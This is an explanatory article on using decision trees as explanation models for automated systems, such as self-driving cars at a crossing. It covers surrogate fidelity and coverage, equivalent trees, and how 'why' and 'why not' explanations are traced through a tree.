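# Decision trees as explanation models: linking a system's actions to the reasons for them

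## What is an explanation model, and what does a decision tree look like as one?

An explanation model is a model of a system that connects the system's actions to the events or conditions that led to them. People and programs use it to explain why a robot, vehicle or piece of software acted as it did. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea for machines in which software controls physical parts, in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*. They began with a passenger in a self-driving car who might ask, "Why are we leaving the highway?" There may be a traffic jam ahead, the car may have reached its destination, or it may need a gas station. The manoeuvre looks the same in all three cases, so the passenger cannot tell the reason by watching the car.

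Their definition requires a behavioural model that captures causal relationships between events and the system's reactions. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, define it more compactly as a causal structure that connects a system's actions with their reasons, which are events that precede the action. Grundt, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour*, still use the 2019 definition. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) defines an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". This definition requires similar outputs but not causal relationships, so a model can meet it without meeting the stricter one.

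The explainee is the person or system that receives the explanation. Schwammberger and Klös list end users, engineers who need to understand a failure, lawyers or members of the public who want to know whether a system is responsible for an accident, and other machines, such as a car that has to cooperate with one from another manufacturer. An engineer may want the value of an internal timer, which means nothing to a passenger. The explanation can come from a different system than the one being explained. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) describes a man who tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, the app that runs his smart home notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself.

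An explanation path is the chain of conditions or events in the explanation model that connects an action to its reasons. For the car on the highway, a path might run from a low fuel gauge to the choice of a gas station to the exit lane. A further step has to turn the path into a sentence or a picture for the explainee.

Blumreiter and colleagues placed these pieces in a procedure with four phases: Monitor, Analyze, Build and Explain (MAB-EX). The system monitors its sensor data and commands, then analyses them to detect whether an explanation is needed, either because somebody has asked or because the behaviour is unusual. It then builds an explanation by evaluating the explanation model, and presents it in a form that suits the explainee. The procedure adapts an older IBM loop for systems that adjust themselves, replacing "plan" and "execute" with "build" and "explain". Beyer, Wisy and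 Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* and describe MAB-EX as largely conceptual, with a partial prototype. Grundt and colleagues tried their method on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre and present it as the first concrete version of the four run-time phases.

An explanation model can take several forms. Blumreiter and colleagues mention state machines, models of a system's goals, and trees.

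### Decision trees, policies and a crossing

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features of a situation. Reading starts at the root, the one test that every situation meets. Each answer leads along a branch, either to another test or to a leaf, and each leaf names an action or a class. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, treat the path from root to leaf as a conjunction, that is, a list of conditions that all hold together, and they take that conjunction as the explanation of the output. Their smallest example is a cup of water in a room at temperature T₁, with a heater that adds T₂. If T₁ is −10 °C and T₂ is 20 °C, the tree's output is "liquid", and the explanation is the rule 0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100. (Decision analysts also draw "decision trees" of choices, chance events and payoffs. Those are a different tool.)

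A policy is the rule, written or learned, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to a single action, from stochastic ones, which define a probability distribution over actions. A decision tree with one action at each leaf is a deterministic policy if it controls the agent.

In this invented example, a car arriving at a crossing runs up to three tests in a fixed order: whether its planned path conflicts with another car's, whether an emergency vehicle is approaching, and whether another car has higher priority. The car stops if any answer is yes and goes if all three are no.

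```
Path conflict?
├── yes: STOP                                    (4 states)
└── no:  Emergency vehicle?
         ├── yes: STOP                           (2 states)
         └── no:  Other car with higher priority?
                  ├── yes: STOP                  (1 state)
                  └── no:  GO                    (1 state)
```

Three yes-or-no features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, but the tree needs only 4 leaves because testing stops at the first yes. All four states with a path conflict end at the same leaf. The car stops in seven of the eight states. If it finds no path conflict but an ambulance is coming, its path through the tree is "no path conflict, emergency vehicle", and it doesn't compare priorities.

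The crossing controller that Schwammberger and Klös analyse is the nearest thing to this in the literature, though it is much more complicated. In their model, a car broadcasts its priority, which grows the longer it waits, and must wait a set time before it may begin its turn. The model treats an emergency vehicle as a car whose priority starts far above everyone else's, with no separate test for it. That priority is high enough to make another car abort a turn it was about to start.

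### Two layouts under one name

The crossing tree starts with conditions and ends with an action. Other trees in this literature start with the observed action at the root and branch into the possible reasons for it. Some researchers call these decision trees too.

Blumreiter and colleagues drew one for a driver who has to stop at roadworks although the road ahead looks free. The root is the event "Vehicle Stops". Each node below it carries a possible reason in plain language, together with a condition on the system's variables that a program can check. Nodes further down give more detail, so an explainee who wants only the gist can stop near the top. In this layout, the stops at the invented crossing look like this:

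```
Car stops
├── because its path conflicts with another car's   [check: path conflict = yes]
├── because an emergency vehicle is approaching     [check: emergency vehicle = yes]
└── because another car has higher priority         [check: higher priority = yes]
```

Suppose a path conflict and an emergency vehicle occur together. The first tree gives one reason, "path conflict", because the car stops testing there. The second gives two reasons, because both checks succeed. In the roadworks case, one car is already coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle has registered to follow it, and the driver hears about both. Neither answer is wrong, since the first tree gives the test that determined the outcome in this procedure and the second gives everything present that could have determined it.

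The action-first layout takes the action as given, so people can't use it to predict what the system will do next, and a successful check shows only that a reason is plausible. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built a chat interface of this kind for underwater vehicles. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the interface returns two possible reasons, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is performing a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later in the mission, the interface has more information and returns only the GPS fix, with high confidence. A conditions-first tree with known features would return only one answer, because each situation reaches exactly one leaf.

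Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call their structure a decision tree. Blumreiter and colleagues describe the same work as a modified fault tree, which seems the better name. Fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Strictly speaking, only the conditions-first layout is a decision tree.

### A tree that decides and a tree that imitates

The crossing tree could be related to the car in two ways, and the drawing could look the same in both. The car's software may run exactly these three tests, in which case the tree is the policy, and a path through it is a record of the computation that produced the action. Or a neural network may drive the car, and somebody may have trained the tree on examples of the network's choices. In that case it is a surrogate tree, a decision tree that imitates another system so that people can read the tree in that system's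 place.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) make the same distinction in different terms in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They use "transparency" when people can inspect the model itself (decision trees are one of their examples) and "explainability" when a separate technique has to explain the model, often after the fact. Surrogates belong to the second group, and Vidal and Ferry warn that such explanations can mislead. State and colleagues distinguish global surrogates, which approximate the whole of an opaque model, from local ones, which approximate it only near the case being explained.

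The underwater tree came from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, so it fits neither description. The method works for any control software because it uses nothing from the software. The explanations were expected to suit operators well, since the expert was an operator. That is a reason to think that operators will understand the explanations, but it is not evidence that the vehicle acted on the conditions in the tree.

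Real surrogates can be much larger than the crossing tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to imitate the neural networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves, with at most 15 tests on any path. An engineer can follow one path through such a tree but can hardly follow the whole tree. Beyer and colleagues deny that even a simple surrogate is an explanation. They consider a decision tree interpretable, but hold that an explanation exists only once something selects content from the tree and communicates it to a particular audience. This fits the MAB-EX scheme, in which the model and the finished explanation belong to different phases.

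### Fidelity and coverage

A surrogate is useful only if it resembles the system it copies. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of situations, under a stated distribution, in which the surrogate picks the same action as the system. Farooq and Iqbal calculate it on situations that they kept out of training. With T for the tree, π for the network's policy and D for the set of test situations:

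fidelity = (number of situations x in D where T(x) = π(x)) ÷ (number of situations in D)

Their trees reached 97.9% on 20,000 such situations, so tree and network disagreed on roughly 420. State and colleagues also use the word for a single leaf, where it means the estimated probability that the opaque model gives the same output as the tree for cases that end there. An explainee who asks about one action is concerned with one leaf, and the figure for that leaf can be far below the tree's average.

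To interpret a fidelity percentage, we also need to know how often each state occurs. Suppose that the car at the crossing runs all three tests, but a surrogate has learned only two of them, path conflict and higher priority. They disagree only when there is an emergency vehicle but no path conflict and no other car with higher priority. In that state, the car stops and the surrogate outputs "go". If all eight states are equally common, fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%. If that state occurs once in a thousand approaches, fidelity is 99.9%, even though the surrogate still has no test for emergency vehicles.

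High fidelity does not mean good performance, either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports on surrogates, simple models that imitate game-playing agents. In RoadRunner, a surrogate tree agreed with its original on only 54.7% of choices but slightly outperformed it. In MsPacman, a surrogate of another type agreed with its original 82.9% of the time and played badly. Despite its performance, the RoadRunner tree is a poor guide to why the original agent moved as it did.

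Coverage is the range of a system's actions and situations for which the explanation model gives a correct account. This is a stricter standard than matching actions. For example, when there is no path conflict but there are both an emergency vehicle and another car with higher priority, the car and the two-test surrogate both stop, so this state counts towards fidelity. But the car stopped because of the emergency vehicle, while the surrogate's path gives the other car's priority as the reason, so the state does not count towards coverage.

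A system also cannot immediately explain behaviour that is missing from its explanation model. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that makes an emergency manoeuvre because the weather has suddenly turned extreme. If the model lacks this behaviour, the car may be able to explain it later, once a person or a learning procedure has extended the model. Blumreiter and colleagues also concede that their action-first trees handle only conditions that designers foresaw and that concern particular states. A driver at the roadworks might ask why a priority vehicle is registered at all. To answer this, the researchers used a different kind of model, which a program can execute and search backwards for the moment when the emergency vehicle registered.

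An explanation model that engineers derive from a system's design has the same gaps as that design. Schwammberger and Klös therefore assume that the design model includes every possible behaviour of the system and represents it accurately. They write that the resulting explanation model is only partial if the design model omits behaviour, and most likely incorrect if it misrepresents behaviour. Leue and colleagues would count only provably correct information as an explanation. They think models of the system itself can meet this standard, but admit that models of its surroundings always idealise. For example, the crossing tree could reproduce the car's software perfectly and still have no test for a cyclist whom the sensors missed.

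## Why is a decision tree thought to contain the reasons for its decisions already?

Suppose the crossing tree is the only software that decides whether the car stops. The case for trees as explanation models is that the car's action then depends only on the tree's tests, so a feature that no test checks, such as the colour of the other car, cannot affect it. Each leaf lies at the end of one path, so every action follows from a list of conditions that anyone can write down. An engineer can therefore copy the reasons for an action from its path, without needing a second program to work them out.

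*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) supports the same conclusion by considering models that need a separate explanation. If the explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong somewhere, and it may use completely different features even where its outputs are almost identical to the original's. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) accept that interpretable models explain themselves faithfully, and they address a drawback of this. A faithful explanation reveals the model's true logic for a whole region of cases, so a company that explains its decisions also helps outsiders copy the model.

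The argument covers only the tree itself, so the path through a surrogate gives the reasons for the surrogate's output.

Even for a tree that controls the car, a faithful record of the decision is not enough to provide a usable explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that any program on a deterministic computer can produce a complete record of its own computation by dumping its memory at every instruction. A program can likewise print all of a neural network's weights and activations. These records are perfectly faithful, but nobody can use them for any but trivial problems. The case for trees therefore has to rest on the form of their record, which is a short path of conditions that a person can check.

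### A tree as a set of rules

Each path of the crossing tree becomes one if-then rule:

```
IF path conflict                                              THEN STOP  (4 states)
IF no path conflict AND emergency vehicle                     THEN STOP  (2 states)
IF no path conflict AND no emergency vehicle
                    AND other car has higher priority         THEN STOP  (1 state)
IF no path conflict AND no emergency vehicle
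                    AND no other car has higher priority      THEN GO    (1 state)
```

No two of these rules can apply at once, because any two paths split at some test, where one requires "yes" and the other "no". Some rule always applies, because every test has a branch for each answer. Exactly one rule therefore applies to each of the eight states, so a program can check the rules in any order and get the same action.

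Joining the stop rules with "or" gives a single formula, an OR of ANDs. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) notes that a program can convert any binary tree to this form in linear time. The "no" conditions in the stopping formula are redundant, and removing them leaves "path conflict OR emergency vehicle OR higher priority". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) shows a tree in which up to 60% of the features on a path are redundant.

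In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) turn the structural argument into a test for models. A model passes if someone gives a verifiable account of every part and a further account of how the parts combine. Decision trees pass easily. Each path is a part, described by an if-then rule that can be checked against the path itself. The parts combine simply, because exactly one path matches any input and the value at its leaf is the prediction.

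A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Such a model could also control the crossing by giving one point each for a path conflict, an emergency vehicle and a higher-priority car, and choosing to stop if the total is at least one. It would pick the same action as the tree in all eight states. But it uses all three features every time, whereas the tree doesn't check the other two once it finds a path conflict. With three features this hardly matters, and Merry and colleagues count small linear models as explainable. Their example of a problematic model has 10,000 features. A reader can look up what any one feature contributes, but knowing that all 10,000 are added together doesn't help them understand the model unless the features fall into meaningful groups.

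In a dense neural network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so every input can contribute to every output and no part has an obvious function of its own. Merry and colleagues give the example of a small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. Its 336 connections form 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible sets, any of which might be a meaningful part. Passing their test shows that a model is explainable, but a model that fails may still be explainable, so they don't conclude that neural networks are unexplainable. They expect that some sparse networks could pass.

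Their verdict seems too generous to large trees. "Exactly one path matches" is true of the drone trees with 1,800 leaves as well as the crossing tree, but it helps a reader about as little as "all 10,000 add up". Large trees are still useful for explaining single actions, since one path is short enough to read. The tests on that path include thresholds, so they also show how the tree used each feature. Sheh and Monteath contrast this with a saliency map, an image that highlights the inputs that mattered most to a network without showing how the network used them.

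### Conditions as incentives

One can call a condition an incentive for an action if it makes that action more likely. At the crossing, the car has three such incentives to go. If all eight states are equally likely, the car goes in one out of eight. If there is no path conflict, it goes in one out of four. If there is also no emergency vehicle, it goes in one out of two, and if no other car has higher priority either, it always goes.

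On the path "no path conflict, emergency vehicle", by contrast, only the emergency vehicle is an incentive to stop. The chance of stopping starts at 7/8, falls to 3/4 when the car finds no path conflict, and rises to 1 when it detects the emergency vehicle. The absence of a conflict is on the path because the tree tests for conflicts first, and a passenger would be puzzled to hear that the car stopped "because there was no path conflict and an ambulance was coming". So any method that turns a path into an explanation has to choose among the path's conditions. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022), which uses trees trained on annotated driving videos to explain a vehicle's actions, treats this choice as selecting a cause from several competing ones.

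"Incentive" here doesn't imply that the car wants anything or that the condition justifies the action, since justification also depends on goals and traffic rules.

Shavit and Moses (2019), in *Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions*, use "incentive" in a different sense, to mean what a decision rule drives the people subject to it to do. They define a person's incentive as the action that leads to the best expected final decision, assuming the person acts optimally afterwards. If a credit model has learned that people on welfare repay less often, struggling parents have an incentive to avoid aid they need. The incentive depends on the person's means as well as on the rule. In one of their examples, somebody who can take two steps should move left, towards a nearby improvement, while somebody who can take three should move right, through a worse position to a better one. At the crossing,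 a driver who learns that the car always stops for a path conflict has an incentive in this sense to pull out in front of it. Identifying that incentive requires modelling the other driver as well as reading the tree.

### Why one reason comes first

A designer can choose the order of the tests, but a program that learns a tree from examples needs a way to choose it. Most such programs are greedy, meaning that they make the locally best choice at each node, which does not guarantee the best tree overall (*Decision Trees*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn). A common measure of "best" is information gain, the amount by which a test reduces entropy.

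Entropy measures uncertainty, here about which action the car will take. It is 0 bits if the action is certain and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. If p is the share of states with a given action, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the actions.

The car stops in seven of the eight equally likely states and goes in one:

H = −(7/8) log₂(7/8) − (1/8) log₂(1/8) ≈ 0.169 + 0.375 ≈ 0.544 bits

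Now test for a path conflict. In the four "yes" states the car always stops, so the entropy is 0. In the four "no" states it stops in three and goes in one, which gives about 0.811 bits. Each answer covers half of the states:

gain ≈ 0.544 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 0.811) ≈ 0.138 bits

The calculation is the same for the other two tests, so all three gain about 0.138 bits and the learner breaks the tie arbitrarily. In scikit-learn the choice can be random, as Lemaître (2019) told users on a mailing list in *Decision tree results sometimes different with scaled data*. According to the parameter documentation on OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning experiments, the program shuffles the features before each split.

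After the first test, the remaining two tie again, so there are six possible trees. All six produce the same action in every state, but the reasons they contain differ. Suppose that a path conflict, an ambulance and a higher-priority car are all present. Two of the trees stop the car because of the conflict, two because of the ambulance and two because of the other car's priority. The reason the passenger hears depends on which tree training happens to produce. If the tree controls the car, that reason is still an accurate record of the computation, but it is not evidence that the car gives more weight to a path conflict than to an ambulance.

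Unequal frequencies can break the tie, but this doesn't help much. Suppose that path conflicts and higher-priority cars each occur in half of all approaches, emergency vehicles occur in 1%, and all three are independent. Testing for a path conflict then gains about 0.307 bits, and testing for an emergency vehicle gains about 0.004. The learner will test for the emergency vehicle last because it is rare, no matter how serious it is.

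McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, studied trees that differ in this way but always make the same predictions. In one experiment, the outcome was positive only if ten features were all present, and two further features were irrelevant. Each feature's importance score varied widely across three equivalent trees trained with different random seeds, and some of the ten scored almost as low as the irrelevant two. In the crossing tree, multiplying each test's gain by the share of states that reach it gives path conflict the lowest score, 0.138 bits, even though the car checks it first. Emergency vehicle scores 0.156 bits and priority 0.250.

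Equivalent trees are also common with real data. McTavish and colleagues collected all small trees that were nearly as good as the best one for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison. They found 12,785 trees on average, but these made only 2,135 different sets of predictions.

Their remedy is to convert the tree into a minimal OR of ANDs, which is the same for all equivalent trees. At the crossing, this is the short formula for stopping, and the car could report every condition in it that holds. However, the formula no longer shows the order of the tests, which an engineer debugging the car may need. Checking only whether two trees are equivalent doesn't require the conversion. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that comparing their paths pair by pair is enough and takes only polynomial time.

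### What the tests can express

A path also explains only as well as its tests can describe the situation. Suppose that a car should go if the gap in traffic is longer than the time it needs to clear the crossing. A person would state this as one comparison, but an ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many tests to express the same rule. If both times can take eight values, from 1 to 8 seconds, the tree needs at least 15 leaves. With 80 values each, it needs at least 159. One of its paths might simplify to "the gap is at most 4 seconds and clearing the crossing takes at least 4". The car should wait in that case, but the reason is that the gap is too short for it to clear the crossing.

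Sheh and Monteath use the same case, a boundary at y = x, and conclude that the resulting rules are as informative to a human as the weights of a neural network. That seems harsh on a single path, which a passenger could still check, but it is fair for the whole tree, since hardly anyone would recognise one simple comparison in 159 leaves. If the designer added "gap minus clearing time" as a feature, a single test would be enough, but the insight would have come from the designer. Some rules are also hard for the learner to find. Scikit-learn's documentation lists XOR, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds, among the concepts that trees do not express easily. If all combinations are equally likely, testing either condition alone gives no information about the result, so a greedy learner has nothing to guide its first split.

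The features must also mean something to the person receiving the explanation. In the controller that Schwammberger and Klös analyse, one condition for starting a turn is that a clock x has reached a constant. They propose that a person label this condition "manoeuvre time exceeded" before the system uses it in explanations for passengers. The invented crossing tree is easy to read because its features already have meaningful names. But in a real car, "path conflict" would be the output of other software, possibly a neural network, and the tree would not show why that software reported a conflict.

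### Readable and self-explaining

A decision tree with short paths and familiar features still doesn't explain itself. In their June 2026 survey, Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at run time. Only 24 of their 105 studies met this definition. Decision trees were the only inherently interpretable models among the standard techniques they reviewed, but they counted them as self-explainable only where developers had added something to produce explanations. One such system has a simple chat interface that summarises the reasoning behind a classification. Another classifies streaming data and presents its reasoning as a graph and text.

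Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, an explanation exists and people can access it at run time. At Level 2, the system detects by itself that its behaviour needs explaining, and at Level 3 it can tailor the explanation to different groups. Level 5 includes answers to what-if questions. No existing system gets past Level 2.

By this standard, the crossing tree alone is at Level 0, because nothing in it produces an explanation. A short program that displays the action and its path on request would probably bring it to Level 1. For Level 2, the car would have to detect that a stop needs explaining, but none of the tree's three tests concerns what the passenger expected.

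## How is an explanation traced through a tree?

A passenger at the crossing might ask why the car stopped, why it didn't go, or what changed when it moved off. A program can answer all three questions from a conditions-first tree, but it has to search the tree differently for each one.

No path in the yes-or-no crossing tree tests the same feature twice, so it is too simple to show every step. Suppose that engineers replace the path-conflict test with two measurements. The gap is the time until the next conflicting car arrives, from 0 to 10 seconds, and the clearing time is the time the car needs to get across, from 1 to 5 seconds. Leaving emergency vehicles and priorities aside for now, the car follows this rather cautious tree:

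```
Gap under 6 s?
├── no:  GO                                  (wide gap)
└── yes: Gap under 3 s?
         ├── yes: STOP                       (narrow gap)
         └── no:  Clearing time under 3 s?
                  ├── yes: GO                (fast crossing)
                  └── no:  STOP              (slow crossing)
```

### Why did the car stop?

Suppose the gap is 5.8 seconds and the clearing time is 4.5 seconds. The program starts at the root and finds that the gap is under 6 seconds but not under 3, and that the clearing time is not under 3. It reaches the slow-crossing leaf with a list of these three tests. Two of them concern the gap, so the program merges them into one interval. The resulting explanation is that the car stopped because the gap was between 3 and 6 seconds and the clearing time was at least 3 seconds.

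In general, the program keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each feature. For example, if a path contains "under 50" and "under 10", the algorithm in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* keeps only "under 10". Merging the tests doesn't change which situations pass them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes each leaf of an ordinary tree as a box in a space where each feature is an axis. The merged limits are the sides of the box.

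In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) read what they call factual explanations directly from these boxes. They trained surrogate trees on the recorded behaviour of agents, including a simulated vehicle on a straight road between two walls. One explanation is that the vehicle accelerated because its position was between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed was between 0.021 and 0.045.

Merging cannot remove a condition made redundant by conditions on other features. The driving-commentary algorithm shortens the list in a cruder way. It scores each feature with SHAP, which estimates how much the feature contributed to a particular prediction. It then keeps the condition with the highest score and any others that score more than half as much. If the gap scored 0.30 and the clearing time 0.10, the passenger would hear only that the gap was between 3 and 6 seconds. That is easy to understand, but it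 no longer guarantees a stop, because the car goes with such a gap if it can clear the crossing in under 3 seconds.

The algorithm also calculates the entropy of the training examples at the leaf as a measure of uncertainty. The entropy was high for one bad explanation but zero for another. In the first video, the car changed to the right lane, but the model predicted that it would go straight on, and the program explained the predicted action ("Traffic light is green"). The entropy was 0.83 bits, the highest in the published examples. In the second video, the program explained a move to the left lane by the car's next goal, which was to move to the right lane. The entropy was 0 because every training example at the leaf had the same action. The car's "goal" in these data was its next action, some frames later, which can help to predict the earlier action but is hardly a reason for it.

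Before tracing a path through a surrogate tree, a program can check that the leaf matches the action the system took. This at least keeps the program from explaining the wrong action.

### Choosing one tree from a forest

The driving explanations came from a random forest, a set of trees that vote on the action. The forest was correct in 75% of test cases, more than a single tree, but it has no single path to trace. The algorithm discards the trees that voted for other actions and collects the paths of the rest. It then picks the tree with the features that recur most often across those paths. If the output is a number, such as an acceleration, the algorithm picks the tree whose prediction is closest to the median.

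Suppose that five trees vote at the yes-or-no crossing when there is a path conflict and an ambulance. Three trees vote to stop because of the conflict, one votes to stop because of the ambulance, and a badly trained one votes to go. The program picks one of the three trees that responded to the conflict and gives the passenger its reason. That reason is typical of the trees that voted to stop, but it comes from one tree's computation, whereas the vote determined the action.

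### Why didn't it go?

A "why not" question contrasts the action with an alternative, which researchers call the foil. To answer it, a program can check every leaf that names the foil, as *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes. It calculates the smallest change to the situation that would lead to each of these leaves, then reports the smallest one overall.

The boxes make this easy. Let x be the current value of a feature, and let l and u be the leaf's lower and upper limits for that feature. The nearest value inside the box is:

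x′ = l if x < l; u if x > u; x otherwise

A feature that is already within the limits keeps its value and drops out of the explanation. Bewley and Lawry divide each change by the feature's range in the data, so that they can compare changes in different units. They keep only the leaves that require the fewest features to change, and among those they choose the closest:

distance = √ Σ ((x′ − x) ÷ range)², summed over the features

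With a gap of 5.8 seconds and a clearing time of 4.5 seconds, the car could reach two GO leaves. The wide-gap leaf requires the gap to be 0.2 seconds longer, a distance of 0.2/10 = 0.02. The fast-crossing leaf requires the clearing time to fall by just over 1.5 seconds, a distance of about 1.5/4 = 0.375. Each requires one feature to change, so the program chooses the closer leaf and answers that the car would have gone if the gap had been at least 6 seconds. Unlike the answer to "why", this answer does not include the clearing time.

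The preference for fewer features can hide how close a decision was. Suppose the gap is 2.9 seconds and the clearing time is 3.1. The car would go if each changed by slightly more than a tenth of a second, a distance of about 0.027. But this changes two features, so Bewley and Lawry's rule chooses the wide-gap leaf, which requires a gap 3.1 seconds longer and lies at a distance of 0.31. A passenger may well prefer this shorter answer, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know how close the car came to moving off.

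The same search works for yes-or-no features, where the distance is the number of features that differ. If the original crossing has both a path conflict and another car with higher priority, the only GO leaf differs in those two features. The car would have gone if neither had been there. The GO leaf also requires that there is no emergency vehicle, but that is already true, so the program leaves it out of the explanation.

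### When a shortcut misses the smallest change

Checking every leaf takes little time, even for a tree with thousands of leaves, but some programs search only along the current path. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the feature values tested on the path, starting with the test nearest the leaf. It sets that feature to a value 0.01 past the threshold and runs the tree again to see whether the action changes. In an example from the game StarCraft II, an agent has three barracks, and its path includes the test "more than 2 barracks". Changing the number to 1.99 switches the tree's output to building a barracks, the action that the question was about.

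Nudging can miss the smallest change because it tries the tests in path order, starting from the leaf. In the crossing with a gap of 5.8 seconds, the test nearest the leaf is on the clearing time, and setting that time to 2.99 seconds changes the output to GO. A program that stops at the first success will report that the car would have gone if it could have cleared the crossing in under 3 seconds. It never tries changing the gap, which was only 0.2 seconds too short.

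Trying every test on the path and comparing the results would fix this case, but not all cases. Suppose the yes-or-no crossing has a path conflict and a higher-priority car. The path through the tree contains only the conflict test. If the program removes the conflict, the tree still outputs STOP because of the other car. Nudging therefore finds no answer, although the GO leaf is only two changes away.

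Programs that measure distance in steps through the tree can make a similar mistake. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) chooses the foil leaf with the fewest tests between it and the current leaf, and the driving-commentary algorithm looks for the closest sibling. Both would choose the fast-crossing leaf here, since it branches from the same test as the slow-crossing leaf. But a few changes to the data can be enough to move a case between leaves that are far apart in the tree. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) makes this point and looks for the leaves that require the fewest such changes. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) also counts changed conditions, though it first ranks training examples by their similarity to the case.

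Searching outward from the current leaf is more useful when each leaf takes a lot of computation to check. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) orders the leaves this way to avoid searching the entire state space. This ordering helps little in a tree with one action at each leaf.

The nearest leaf may also represent the system poorly, because in a learned tree it may rest on only a few examples or have a high error rate. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* proposes weighting each step through the tree so that the search can select a leaf that is further away but more accurate. The explanation may be longer, but it holds in more cases.

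Some small changes are not worth mentioning. A passenger in a long, slow truck learns little from hearing that a faster vehicle would have gone. The driving-commentary algorithm therefore lets designers mark features as fixed, which means an explanation cannot change them. With the clearing time fixed, the algorithm rejects the fast-crossing leaf and moves up the tree. The narrow-gap leaf is also STOP, so it continues to the wide-gap leaf. It then finds the lowest test that the two paths share, "gap under 6 seconds", and reverses the answer. A full leaf search can apply the same restriction by skipping every leaf that requires a fixed feature to change.

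*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses the point where two paths separate in a tree of goals rather than a decision tree. The goals belong to a BDI agent, a program built around beliefs, desires and intentions. The method leaves out most conditions that apply to both the action and the foil, which is the alternative it is compared with. It keeps the conditions at the closest common ancestor of the action and the foil, because the agent chose between them there.

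In a forest, a "why not" answer must also be checked against the vote of all the trees. Suppose three trees have learned to go when the gap is at least 5.9, 6.0 and 6.3 seconds. A "why not" answer taken from the first tree is wrong for a gap of 5.95 seconds, because the other two trees still vote to stop. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) avoids this error by requiring the change to produce the desired result in the vote of the whole forest. The driving-commentary algorithm for counterfactuals does not include this check.

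### When nobody names the foil

At a crossing where the car can only stop or go, the foil is obvious. But a passenger who asks why the car is changing lanes may have expected it to stop, or to stay in its lane. If nobody specifies the foil, the driving-commentary algorithm takes it from the closest sibling leaf that has a different action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* considers every action the agent could have chosen instead, and includes any factor that would belong in the explanation if one of those actions were the foil.

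*Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a program that explains the if-then rules of an automated home or office and tries to predict what the person expected. It favours rules that the person created, rules that fire often, rules that it has explained before, and rules whose conditions resemble those of the rule that fired. It measures this similarity as the number of conditions the two rules share divided by the number of distinct conditions in both rules combined. In the paper's example, one rule turns on a fan if the room is above 25 °C and someone is there. Another turns on the air conditioning if both of these hold and it is summer. The rules share two of three conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

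This seems better than relying on the shape of the tree, because a passenger doesn't know which leaves are siblings. But the final message is less precise than one from a leaf search. It lists all the conditions of the rule that fired, even those shared with the expected rule, which can't explain the difference.

### What changed?

Now suppose the car is waiting with a gap of 3.5 seconds and a clearing time of 3.2 seconds. One car passes, and the next is further away, so the gap increases to 7 seconds. The clearing time also increases, to 3.4 seconds. The waiting car then goes, and the passenger asks what changed.

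The program could use the new situation as the contrast and report that the car went because the gap became 7 seconds and the clearing time became 3.4. Bewley and Lawry call this kind of answer uninformative and tautological. It includes every feature that changed, whether or not it mattered, and gives the full size of each change. Here, the longer clearing time did not help make the car go, and a gap of 6 seconds would have been enough.

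An ordinary "why not" search from the old situation doesn't work either. The closest GO leaf is the fast-crossing one, which requires the clearing time to fall by just over 0.2 seconds. But the clearing time rose, so it cannot have made the car go.

Bewley and Lawry therefore add a restriction. The box with the chosen point and the new situation at opposite corners must contain only situations with the new action. Among the points that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the old situation. A point with a 3.5-second gap and a clearing time just under 3 seconds fails, because its box includes a gap of 4 seconds with a clearing time of 3.2 seconds, where the car stops. A point with a 6-second gap and the old clearing time passes, because the car goes everywhere in its box. This point differs from the old situation only in the gap, so the answer is that the car went because the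 gap reached 6 seconds.

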